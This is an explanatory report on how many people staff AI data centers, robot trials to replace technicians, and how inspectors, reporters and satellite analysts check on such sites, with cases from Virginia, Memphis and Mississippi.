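A data center should be easier to run without people than a factory or a port. It takes in electricity and data and sends out data, so nobody has to move raw materials or finished goods. Engineers can also manage its software remotely. But its computers, pumps and cables break, and people still do most of the repairs by hand. For now, the large technology companies keep staff at their AI sites around the clock.

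### Inside a hyperscale site

From the road, a hyperscale site looks like a group of warehouses behind a fence, with floodlights and guards. Robot dogs patrol some sites, Fortune (2026) reported. The median hyperscale building in the United States covers about 20,400 square meters, nearly three soccer fields, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). AI campuses can be far bigger. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a 1.2 GW site on roughly 1,100 acres, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026).

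Most of the valuable equipment is in the server halls, where racks stand in long rows. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air in through the front of each rack and blow hot air out the back into an aisle that is often enclosed. The newest AI racks produce too much heat for this, so pipes bring liquid to metal plates that sit on the chips. The liquid then passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside.

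A large data center's electrical system can contain thousands of separate pieces of equipment. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026) describes a model site with 500 MW of computing in 34 halls. Two hundred identical 2.5 MW power blocks feed the halls, each with its own transformer, switchboard and standby generator. The site also has 800 uninterruptible power supply modules, whose batteries cover short interruptions, and 2,400 units that distribute power to the racks.

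Operators in a control room watch temperatures, coolant flow and electrical loads, and send someone out when an alarm goes off. The engineers who decide what programs run on the servers usually work elsewhere and may never have seen the building. They can restart or reassign machines remotely. So the people on site can physically reach every computer but generally don't know what it is computing.

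### A technician's week

Much of the work in the halls is simple and repetitive. When a server stops responding, software opens a repair request and a technician goes to the rack to restart the server, push a loose component back into its socket or replace a part. Cable work is a large share of the job. AI training links thousands of chips by optical fiber, and a speck of dust on the end of a fiber can spoil a connection, so technicians clean the fibers. They also replace the plug-in transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. According to Microsoft Research, hardware failures are common in large AI systems, and repairs can take many hours or even days.

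Other crews maintain the building by changing filters, checking pumps, testing the coolant for contamination and replacing aging batteries. At the model 500 MW site, checking each battery module and each distribution unit once a year would mean checking about 15 modules and 46 units every week, not counting repairs. Logistics workers receive new servers and return or destroy old parts.

The rooms are unpleasant, and parts of them are dangerous. Air in an enclosed hot aisle can pass 40 degrees Celsius. Fans in air-cooled halls are often loud enough that technicians need hearing protection. A full Nvidia rack of the type companies began installing in 2025 weighs about 1.4 tonnes and could crush someone if it tipped. In the electrical rooms, a short circuit can cause an arc flash, an explosion of hot gas and molten metal. Electricians normally cut the power and lock the switch before they open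 electrical equipment, and the servers can keep running during this work only if spare equipment carries the load.

Liquid cooling removes many of the fans, so the hall becomes quieter and usually cooler. But a technician now has to disconnect coolant lines before pulling out a server, and a leak can ruin equipment worth millions of dollars. These conditions limit how long people can stay and what training they need, though they don't keep people out altogether. They also give owners a safety argument for sending a machine instead.

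### How many people work there?

Estimates of data center jobs differ by a factor of more than ten, largely because they include different groups of workers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, is the most careful public source. Company representatives told the commission that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers. Half are managers, engineers and technicians who work for the data center company or its tenants. The other half are contractors, such as electricians, pipefitters and guards. This comes to one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers.

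About 1,500 people work on a single building at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. The headline figure of 74,000 data center jobs a year in Virginia can therefore mislead. JLARC attributes 59,000 of those jobs to the construction phase, and the total includes jobs at suppliers and in the restaurants and shops where workers spend their wages. Only 4,400 are for direct employees operating data centers. JLARC estimates that operations employed a little over 8,000 people in fiscal year 2023, including full-time contractors.

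For hyperscale campuses, Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, give a typical operations staff of 50 to 200 and a typical power draw of 100 to 500 MW. They don't say which staff goes with which size. Pairing the smallest staff with the largest campus, and the largest staff with the smallest campus, gives the widest possible range:

50 ÷ 500 MW = 0.1 people per MW

200 ÷ 100 MW = 2 people per MW

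If small campuses have 50 people and large ones have 200, they have 0.5 and 0.4 people per MW, so a 1 GW campus would need 400 to 500 people. The range widens to 100 to 2,000 if a large campus can have 50 people and a small one 200, but this is unlikely because a larger campus normally has more equipment to look after.

Virginia's figures give more workers per megawatt. A 250,000-square-foot building with 50 workers would draw about 36 MW at the median power density in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions*, so it would have 1.4 workers per MW. Statewide, about 8,000 workers and 5,050 MW give 1.6 workers per MW.

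| Basis of the estimate | People | Power | People per MW | Scaled to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, small staff on a large campus | 50 | 500 MW | 0.1 | 100 |
| Bahar and Wright, large staff on a large campus | 200 | 500 MW | 0.4 | 400 |
| Bahar and Wright, small staff on a small campus | 50 | 100 MW | 0.5 | 500 |
| JLARC, typical building | 50 | about 36 MW | 1.4 | 1,400 |
| JLARC, whole state | about 8,000 | 5,050 MW | 1.6 | 1,600 |
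| Bahar and Wright, large staff on a small campus | 200 | 100 MW | 2 | 2,000 |

The range is wide partly because Virginia's count includes contractors, while a company's count of its own employees does not. A "facility" can also mean one building or a campus of ten, and Bahar and Wright apply their range of 50 to 200 to a campus in one passage and to a facility in another. They rely on industry sources because, they write, nobody directly observes staffing on site. Meta's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, exceeds their range, with more than 300 operations jobs according to a photo caption in a magazine version of their work, *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*.

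Scaling up from Virginia's older data centers may overstate the staff of a new AI campus. Technicians look after racks and cables, and an AI rack can draw more than ten times as much power as an ordinary one, so a hall full of AI racks would need far fewer people per megawatt if each rack needed the same amount of attention. AI racks probably need more attention, because they are more complex and run harder, but it would be surprising if they needed ten times as much.

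Oracle, which operates several very large AI sites, gives higher numbers. Its senior vice president Pitcock (2026) writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that a site typically has more than a thousand workers as operations begin and grow. Oracle expects to hire nearly 8,000 people in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin, or about 1,600 for each of the five campuses he names. These campuses are enormous, so the numbers can be consistent with 50 workers in a building. A thousand people at Abilene's full 1.2 GW would be 0.8 per MW, less than Virginia's average. The claim is plausible, but it is a company's forecast of its own hiring at a time when it needs local support. Pitcock also does not separate technicians from guards and logistics staff or explain whether contractors count.

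Other forecasts include many jobs outside the building. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, cites a study forecasting that a 100 MW AI data center would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs, or 18.6 per MW, more than ten times Virginia's rate. The study models how spending moves through the economy. Two companies with an interest in the result, Scala Data Centers and Norgás, paid for it.

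Bahar and Wright also estimated, in a May 2026 paper, that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent after a county got its first large data center, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county. They have since revised this drastically. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a data center with places where one was announced and then canceled. This is a fairer test, because companies tend to choose counties that are already growing. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but in a typical county that amounted to only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. Georgia Tech also reports job gains in metropolitan counties and no measurable gains elsewhere.

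The revised result is close to the number of people who work on a typical campus, so the campus may create few other jobs nearby. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all fund Brookings, but they gain little from such a modest finding.

### The workers missing from the photographs

Pitcock begins his article with a question he expects from the public: "Do people really work there?" People ask this partly because the industry has spent years publishing pictures without anyone in them. In *The Data Center as Technological Wilderness*, the anthropologist Taylor (2019) describes fieldwork in data centers that had staff at all hours, every day of the year, with cleaners, engineers, guards and salespeople coming and going. The companies' photographs showed empty corridors in blue neon light and left out the offices, kitchens and toilets, along with the people who used them.

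A photographer told Taylor that most clients asked him to keep workers out of the pictures. During a shoot he repeatedly had to ask technicians to step aside. "You don't want some bloke there fixing a server in his jeans," he said. The head of a British cloud company gave a commercial reason. He considered human error the main cause of outages, so he thought a less human-looking building seemed safer to customers.

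Taylor compares these pictures with wilderness photography. Photographers and painters of the American West often left out the people who lived there, which made the land look untouched and could help justify removing them. Taylor notes that the political conditions are very different, but the comparison is still useful because it draws attention to what viewers conclude from such pictures. If a data center seems to run by itself, viewers are unlikely to ask about the technicians' hours and safety, or about what the technicians might notice.

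Liam Young's phrase "architecture without people" leaves out the same workers. Taylor found that even the unstaffed sites the industry calls "lights-out" needed regular visits for inspection and repair.

Companies now have reasons to make a data center look empty to some audiences and well staffed to others. Customers who worry about outages may like an empty building, while a county board deciding on a permit wants to hear about jobs. Photographs and hiring forecasts cannot replace a count of the people on each shift, by employer and task, which companies rarely publish.

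Taylor's fieldwork predates the AI building boom, so it did not include the giant campuses of 2026. One executive told him that unstaffed data centers would soon be normal, and that might still happen if robots become more capable.

### Meta's robot technicians

Meta is testing several robots on work that technicians do by hand. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting on the trials, which drew on interviews with current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practicing cable work at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa. Meta is also trying a Kinova robotic arm that switches servers off and on again. At the Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots push loose hardware components back into place.

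These are trials, and the Watney robots still work more slowly than people and under supervision. Meta already uses other machines at several sites to move racks and track inventory, and had shown an early version of the rack movers by 2023. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorized carts that carry up to 1,500 kilograms, which Meta tested partly to prevent injuries. Moving a heavy object across a flat floor is much easier for a robot than finding one cable among hundreds and unplugging it without disturbing the others.

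Even the inventory robots have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Their cameras see only in grayscale, so they can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. The robots need time to recharge, and according to tbreak's summary of WIRED's article, people have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the AI computers it most needs to maintain. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

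In the coverage, a single Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. The worker had thought physical jobs were safe for a while and no longer did. Meta itself has not made that forecast. If 10 of the 50 people in a typical Virginia building did such work, a robot that took over 80 percent of it would replace the work of eight people, or 16 percent of the staff. The electricians, pipefitters and guards would still be there. But the estimate deserves some weight, because someone who does this work every day can judge well how much of it is routine.

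Meta says it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programs to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year. This is compatible with the robot trials, because a company building as fast as Meta could use robots to run many more halls with the same number of technicians.

Hyperscale Data, a smaller company formerly called Ault Alliance, has announced a more ambitious plan to put humanoid robots to work in its own data center in Michigan. According to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026), its subsidiary Omnipresent Robotics planned to start building the first 30 in the third quarter of 2026. To show that humanoids can maintain a data center, the company would need repair times and failure rates from the Michigan site.

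Instead of waiting for humanoids, a company can change the equipment so that a simpler robot can handle it. Floridi calls this enveloping. Microsoft Research is taking this approach, designing hardware and software together for modular robots that handle transceivers and clean fibers. If manufacturers settled on connectors that suit a robot's gripper better than human fingers, aisles might eventually become too narrow for a person. Bringing people back would then be much harder than at Altoona, where a technician can take over as soon as a robot gets stuck.

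### Under the sea and in orbit

Some computers already run where no technician can reach them. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than air, and lowered it onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. When engineers raised it in 2020, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. The company suggested that this was because of the nitrogen and the absence of people who bump into equipment.

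This is the best evidence that a data center can be more reliable without people in it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the nitrogen from the effect of having no people inside. The cylinder was also tiny by current standards. It drew about 240 kilowatts, roughly as much as one or two AI racks, and held ordinary servers rather than densely packed AI machines. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer building undersea data centers.

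Chinese companies have continued to put data centers undersea. Highlander has operated commercial capsules off the island of Hainan since 2023, and builders near Shanghai finished the first stage of an undersea data center powered by offshore wind in October 2025. At its planned 24 MW, the whole Shanghai project would have less capacity than the typical data center building in Virginia.

The gap between what operates and what companies propose is even wider in orbit. Chinese organizations launched 12 satellites for AI computing in May 2025, the start of a planned network of 2,800. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip that November and ran AI models on it. Google has announced plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data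 centers. We can learn little from a few chips in orbit about the cost or reliability of running gigawatts of computing there.

These projects don't solve the problem of repair. Operators install spare servers, leave broken ones unrepaired and eventually replace the whole capsule or satellite. A company could do the same on land by locking a hall and accepting that it would slowly lose capacity. Whether that makes sense depends on how often the equipment fails and how much it costs.

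### How long could a site keep going?

When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models in 2024, it used 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Over 54 days it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. About half came from faulty GPUs or their memory. Meta reported that software handled almost all the interruptions and that the job needed significant manual intervention only three times. The software could restart the work on other machines while technicians dealt with the broken ones.

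Those figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the site would lose computing capacity without technicians. If each of the 220 faults in GPUs or their memory had permanently disabled one GPU, the site would have lost about 9 percent of its GPUs in a year at that rate. But each server held eight GPUs, and if each fault had put a different server out of use, 11 percent of the servers would have been gone after 54 days. The real loss would probably fall between these two rates, because a restart fixes some faults. Without technicians, the site would therefore lose capacity over weeks and months rather than stop at once.

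The building could fail more suddenly. Spare pumps and electrical equipment cover the first breakdown, but if nobody repairs it, the next one may shut down a whole hall. A liquid-cooled AI rack can overheat within minutes of losing its coolant. Remote operators could see the overheating and switch off the servers, but they couldn't replace a pump.

Data center owners have less financial reason to remove people than warehouse owners do. At Virginia's rate of 1.6 workers per MW and average pay of about $100,000, wages come to roughly $160,000 per MW each year. The Brazilian study estimates the investment in a 100 MW AI data center at 25 billion reais, or about $45 million per MW, so annual wages are well below 1 percent of the investment. If removing the staff caused even 1 percent more of the site's value to sit broken or idle, the owner would probably lose money.

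If people cause most outages, the same arithmetic would favor an empty building, because a small gain in reliability would be worth more than all their wages. So the decision depends mainly on whether technicians prevent more trouble than they cause. Microsoft's cylinder suggests that ordinary servers do better in sealed rooms, but Meta's difficulties with GB300 cabling suggest that AI hardware still needs skilled technicians. For the first premise of the argument about buildings, this means that competition will favor sites without people once robots become reliable, and that owners have little reason to hurry before then.

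The technicians' bargaining power may already be weaker than their importance suggests. Dockworkers can stop a port on the first day of a strike. If data center technicians walked out, software would work around equipment failures for days or weeks, and the company could bring in staff from other sites or move some of the computing elsewhere. The electricians and pipefitters who build data centers are in a stronger position, especially while companies are competing to build. A union representative in Northern Virginia told JLARC that the union's apprentice classes had grown from 300 people to 500 because of demand from data centers. A strike by those workers could delay new halls, though it would not shut down existing ones.

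Robots will probably take over routine cable work and restarts first, perhaps within a few years at companies that redesign their hardware for them. Repairs to pumps and high-voltage equipment should take longer, because the faults vary more and a mistake can kill someone or shut down a hall. AI has improved too quickly for anyone to predict either date confidently. Owners replace most of their computer equipment about every five years, so even a hall that ran unattended between upgrades would need crews, or very capable robots, to remove the old racks and connect the new ones.

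## Who can enter and inspect an automated facility?

A data center or dark factory with hardly any staff must admit government inspectors on much the same terms as any other industrial building. In the United States, building, fire, workplace-safety and environmental inspectors all have legal rights of entry. Each right covers a particular kind of hazard, and none covers what the computers are computing.

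Building inspectors come mostly during construction. They check the structure, wiring and exits at set stages and must approve the building before anyone may use it. Fire inspectors come back later to look at things like sprinklers, fuel tanks and battery rooms. Under the model building code that most American states and cities have adopted, an inspector who wants to enter an empty building must make a reasonable effort to find the owner and ask to be let in.

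Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enter premises that contain a source of emissions, read the records and take samples. Diesel generators are such a source, so the EPA can inspect a data center that has them even if nobody works there.

Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, can examine machines, equipment and materials, and question workers in private. The section of OSHA's founding law that grants these powers, *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*, applies only to places "where work is performed by an employee". A robot hall that technicians visit once a week should still qualify. A hall that nobody ever entered might fall outside the law, though almost no such halls exist so far.

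### When an inspector needs a warrant

On September 11, 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He didn't, and Barlow refused to let him in. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). It held that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect businesses as well as homes, so an inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry.

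The same decision made the warrant easy to get. Unlike the police, OSHA can get one without evidence of a violation, by showing a judge that it chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can return unannounced.

The U.S. Supreme Court generally requires a warrant for inspections of commercial property, but it has made an exception for industries with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms, because people who enter those businesses know to expect it. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court confirmed that laws allowing inspections without a warrant can be constitutional. Data centers have no such history, so an owner could probably insist on a warrant, which would delay an inspection but not prevent it.

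Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British inspectors may enter any premises without a warrant at a reasonable time if they have reason to think it necessary, and at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. The act also covers risks that a business creates for the public, so inspectors may enter a facility even if no employees work inside.

A side remark in the Barlow's decision may matter more for automated sites than its rule about warrants. The justices wrote that what employees observe in their daily work is "beyond the employer's reasonable expectation of privacy", and that employees are free to report it. A technician can therefore tell OSHA about a room that an inspector couldn't enter without a warrant. If the owner replaces her with a robot, the government has the same right to enter but no longer has a witness, and the robot's video belongs to the owner.

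### What triggers a visit

OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal year 2025. Workers' complaints prompted 6,664 of them, or 22 percent, and deaths and other catastrophes prompted another 909. About 46 percent were planned in advance. Planned visits are unlikely to make up for the lack of complaints at a site with few workers. At the time of the Barlow's case, OSHA chose sites for these visits partly by how many employees were exposed to danger, and Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) reports that planned visits now focus on high-hazard industries like construction, manufacturing and warehousing. A data center might therefore be inspected while hundreds of people are building it, but rarely once it opens.

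SafetyRecord's *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services OSHA Inspections and Citations* (2026), a rough compilation of OSHA records, lists 551 inspections in that industry between 2003 and early September 2026, or about 23 a year nationwide. Complaints prompted 59.5 percent of them, and only 16.7 percent were planned. After a complaint in March 2021, OSHA partially inspected an Amazon data center in Sterling, Virginia, and found no violations.

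OSHA inspectors seldom visit this industry, and usually only after a complaint. But the industry category includes ordinary offices and may miss data centers that OSHA recorded under another industry. The figures also cover different periods. To show that automation itself reduces inspections, a researcher would have to compare sites with similar hazards but different numbers of workers, and nobody seems to have done that.

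Fewer visits to a site with few workers may also be reasonable, because OSHA exists to protect workers. The public still loses an indirect benefit, since an official who occasionally walks through the building might notice a problem. Staff cuts make that less likely at every workplace, automated or not. OSHA's head has said that the agency lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and total inspections fell by 13 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

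### Google's water in Botetourt County

Outsiders who can't enter a site can ask the government for records about it. In June 2025, officials in Botetourt County, Virginia, announced that Google had bought 312 acres in an industrial park. That September, the Western Virginia Water Authority approved two agreements to supply the site with water. Henri Gendreau, who founded the local news outlet The Roanoke Rambler, asked for the agreements and received copies with the amounts of water blacked out.

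WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports that the authority withheld the figures because it considered them proprietary, which would exempt them from Virginia's Freedom of Information Act, and because it had signed an NDA with Google. Economic development officials defend such agreements as a way to win a company's trust while it is still choosing a location. But the authority's director, Mike McEvoy, said that in his experience companies stopped caring about confidentiality once they had announced a project, and that Google's agreement was the first to continue after that.

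Gendreau sued, and in November Judge Leisa Ciaffone ruled that the authority had to release the figures. The authority and Google asked the state's court of appeals to pause her order, but the court refused twice. Meanwhile, Gendreau's lawyers asked Ciaffone to fine McEvoy and hold him in contempt. The authority handed over the records shortly before a hearing scheduled for March 3, 2026.

The contracts entitle Google to 2 million gallons of water a day by January 2028 and allow for a possible increase to 8 million. The authority's largest customer at the time, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, used 260,000 gallons a day, so Google would start at nearly eight times as much. The Roanoke Rambler, the plaintiff, wrote in *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing* that the authority had spent months hiding "what everybody already knew."

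WFIR (2026) reported that Google formally announced the project on March 26 and published its own projection of 2 million gallons a day for each building. Google was willing to publish this figure in March, so it is unlikely to have been a valuable secret in February. Google may have had a better reason for secrecy before it bought the land, but it already owned the site when Gendreau asked for the contracts.

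In The Dalles, Oregon, Google paid for the city's lawsuit against a newspaper that had requested the company's water-use figures. Fortune reports that Google used 355 million gallons there in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total.

Lawyers for Google and the water authority said no Virginia ruling other than the Botetourt one had ordered the release of a data center's water use. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, so officials can still refuse such requests and reporters may have to sue. The case also didn't cover electricity. Appalachian Power confirmed that it had signed its own NDA, and when the water figures came out, the public still didn't know how the site would get its power.

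### Counting turbines in Memphis

In June 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced it would build a supercomputer called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Soon afterwards, neighbors noticed gas turbines, which generate electricity on site and release nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. That August, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, asked the Shelby County Health Department for the turbines' air permits, but the department had none. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported the county's position, and officials later cited an exemption for turbines that stay for up to 364 days.

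In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring, the Law Center sent a photographer up in a small plane, and the pictures showed 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't show whether the turbines were running, so the Law Center arranged another flight with a thermal camera and found more than 30 operating.

The Law Center tells this story in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. It was a party to the dispute and its account reads as partisan, but other people can check the photographs. In June 2025, the Law Center gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. xAI then removed the extra turbines. The health department approved the other 15 on July 2 and required equipment to reduce their emissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale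 AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* analyzes a satellite image from October that shows 12 turbines, which is within the limit.

The images showed that the mayor was wrong and, together with the threat of a lawsuit, seem to have changed what xAI did. But regulators had known since the first summer that turbines were running without a permit and had decided that the law didn't require one, so being able to enter and inspect the site would not have changed their decision.

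In Southaven, Mississippi, xAI installed turbines to power a second data center, Colossus 2. The state regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt from permits because they sat on trailers. In January 2026, the EPA stated that even portable turbines need permits. DroneXL (2026) reported that thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running. The EPA referred questions about them to the state. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued in April over the earlier operation without a permit.

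On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss that lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's opinion does not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling came more than two years after the Law Center first asked for permits in Memphis, and the case continues.

### What satellites can and can't see

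Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses similar evidence to monitor the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. The cooling equipment outside has to match the heat that the servers give off, so its size indicates how much power they draw. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units in a satellite image, measure their fans and compare them with specifications for hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

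IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is what the computers draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

Permits are the other main source of information. Backup generators need an air permit, and the application often lists how many there are and how much power each can produce. Some applications include blueprints or the owner's name. Six sources of different kinds gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

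The number of chips in a building can be estimated from its power capacity. For a site like Abilene, Epoch assumes by default that the whole facility can draw 1.4 times as much power as its computers, which leaves 105 of the building's 147 MW for computing. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding hardware, the building can power roughly 50,000 of them.

These estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. Still, where Epoch could compare the cooling model's results with another figure, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. Limited coverage is a bigger weakness. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch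 estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

Satellite images are especially useful for checking companies' claims about construction. In April 2025, Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from earlier that month that showed unfinished foundations. In August the steel still looked incomplete.

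Once a building has a roof, overhead images can't show which chips are inside, who rents them or what they are computing. A data center that trains a dangerous model looks the same from above as one that serves videos, as long as both use the same cooling equipment. Leases and contracts may contain some of the missing information, but companies often keep them secret.

### Fences, drones and robot dogs

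Owners have good reasons to keep strangers out. Epoch estimates that a data center with 1 GW of total power capacity costs around $30 billion. It may hold the private data of millions of people, and a visitor who touches the wrong equipment in its electrical rooms could die. Letting anyone walk in would also alarm customers.

Guards and fences do most of the work of controlling entry to a facility, and robots are beginning to help. Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot called Spot for $175,000 to $300,000. It patrols on its own, streams video around the clock and alerts people to intruders, and the company estimates that it pays for itself within two years. According to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026), customers also want it to look for leaks and other hazards. If Spot replaces the guards and technicians who do this work, fewer people will be on site who could witness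 what happens there.

Laws add to the physical barriers. Trespass is illegal everywhere, and several states have raised the penalties for it at "critical infrastructure" such as power plants. A data center with its own substation or turbines might qualify. Texas also restricts drone flights below 400 feet over listed facilities, including power plants and substations, with exceptions for the government, the owner and some commercial operators. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so a reporter in Texas has almost no legal way to fly one directly over such a site.

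Planes and satellites face fewer restrictions than inspectors on the ground. After Dow refused to let the EPA inspect a chemical plant, the agency hired a photographer to fly over it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) that the EPA hadn't needed a warrant. To avoid this kind of inspection, an owner would have to put the equipment under a roof, which is difficult for a machine that has to blow out hot exhaust.

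None of these barriers can lawfully stop an inspector who has a warrant. They mainly affect residents, journalists and campaigners, who have no right of entry. But in Memphis and Botetourt County, those groups revealed the facts, so restrictions on them could matter a great deal even if every official keeps the right to enter.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

American nuclear power plants have armed guards, layers of fencing and rooms where radiation makes it unsafe to stay. They are harder for a stranger to enter than almost any data center. Yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two resident inspectors at each operating plant, who work there daily.

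Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) free office space and, once they have followed the rules on identification and safety, the same immediate access as its own employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC can impose these rules because no one may run a reactor without its license. It began placing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the public readily accepted that a reactor could be dangerous. A data center needs local and state permits, but no federal agency licenses it to operate.

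Cost would not be a serious obstacle to copying the system. The NRC charges plants roughly $300 per hour of staff time. Two inspectors each working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $1.2 million a year, or 0.004 percent of the $30 billion it takes to build a 1 GW data center. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder. Inspectors who spend years at one site may also start to see things the way the company does, so the NRC limits how long they can stay. It recently raised the limit at nuclear fuel plants from seven years to ten and added guidance on staying objective.

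Even a well-established inspection program can shrink. In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that would reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent when combined with changes from 2025 and others still being proposed. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites 25 years of improving performance as justification and says that the resident inspectors will stay. In April, the agency also approved plans to cut the resources for security inspections by about half. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the NRC dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important parts into other procedures.

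That may be sensible, since hours spent on checks that find nothing could go to better use. But inspections can also find little because they work, since people tend to be careful when they know someone will look. An NRC employee told CNN, in a report that KEYT carried, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find."

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can talk to hundreds of workers, ask why a pump sounds odd and hear what the night shift is worried about. An inspector at a dark factory or a lightly staffed data center would have few people to ask. To learn as much, she would need the right to read the machines' records, and probably sensors that the owner doesn't control.

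## Who decides whether a data center gets built?

Residents have the most influence over a data center before construction starts, because the developer still needs other people's permission. In the United States, the decision is split among several parties. An owner has to sell the land, a city or county usually has to approve what goes on it, utilities have to supply electricity and water, and the state often offers a tax break. Residents can speak or vote at only some of these stages.

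### The ordinary path

Developers often begin with an option, a contract that lets them buy land later at a fixed price. They can then find out whether the site will get enough power before they buy the land. They don't have to tell the neighbors, and the buyer named in the contract may be a shell company, which exists only to hold property or sign agreements for someone else.

The next step depends on zoning, the local rules about what people may build where. If the rules already allow data centers on the site, the developer can build "by right". Planning staff check the drawings against the written rules and can't reject the project because neighbors object. Otherwise, the developer has to apply for a rezoning or a special permit. Residents can speak at a public hearing, and then elected officials vote. They can refuse the project or attach conditions, such as noise limits. States Newsroom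 lists noise among the harms that Virginia's local governments have tools to control.

Conditions help only if someone enforces them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, concludes that the enforcement provisions in most agreements and ordinances are still theoretical. Water utilities and environmental groups complained to its researchers that they had no standard reports for checking whether a site's water use matched what the developer had promised.

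Residents have less say over electricity. The developer negotiates with a utility, and state regulators may review the contract or the rates. Anyone can usually comment, but the hearings are technical and may be hundreds of miles away. A water authority may vote on its contract in public, as the one serving Botetourt County did, and still keep the amount of water secret.

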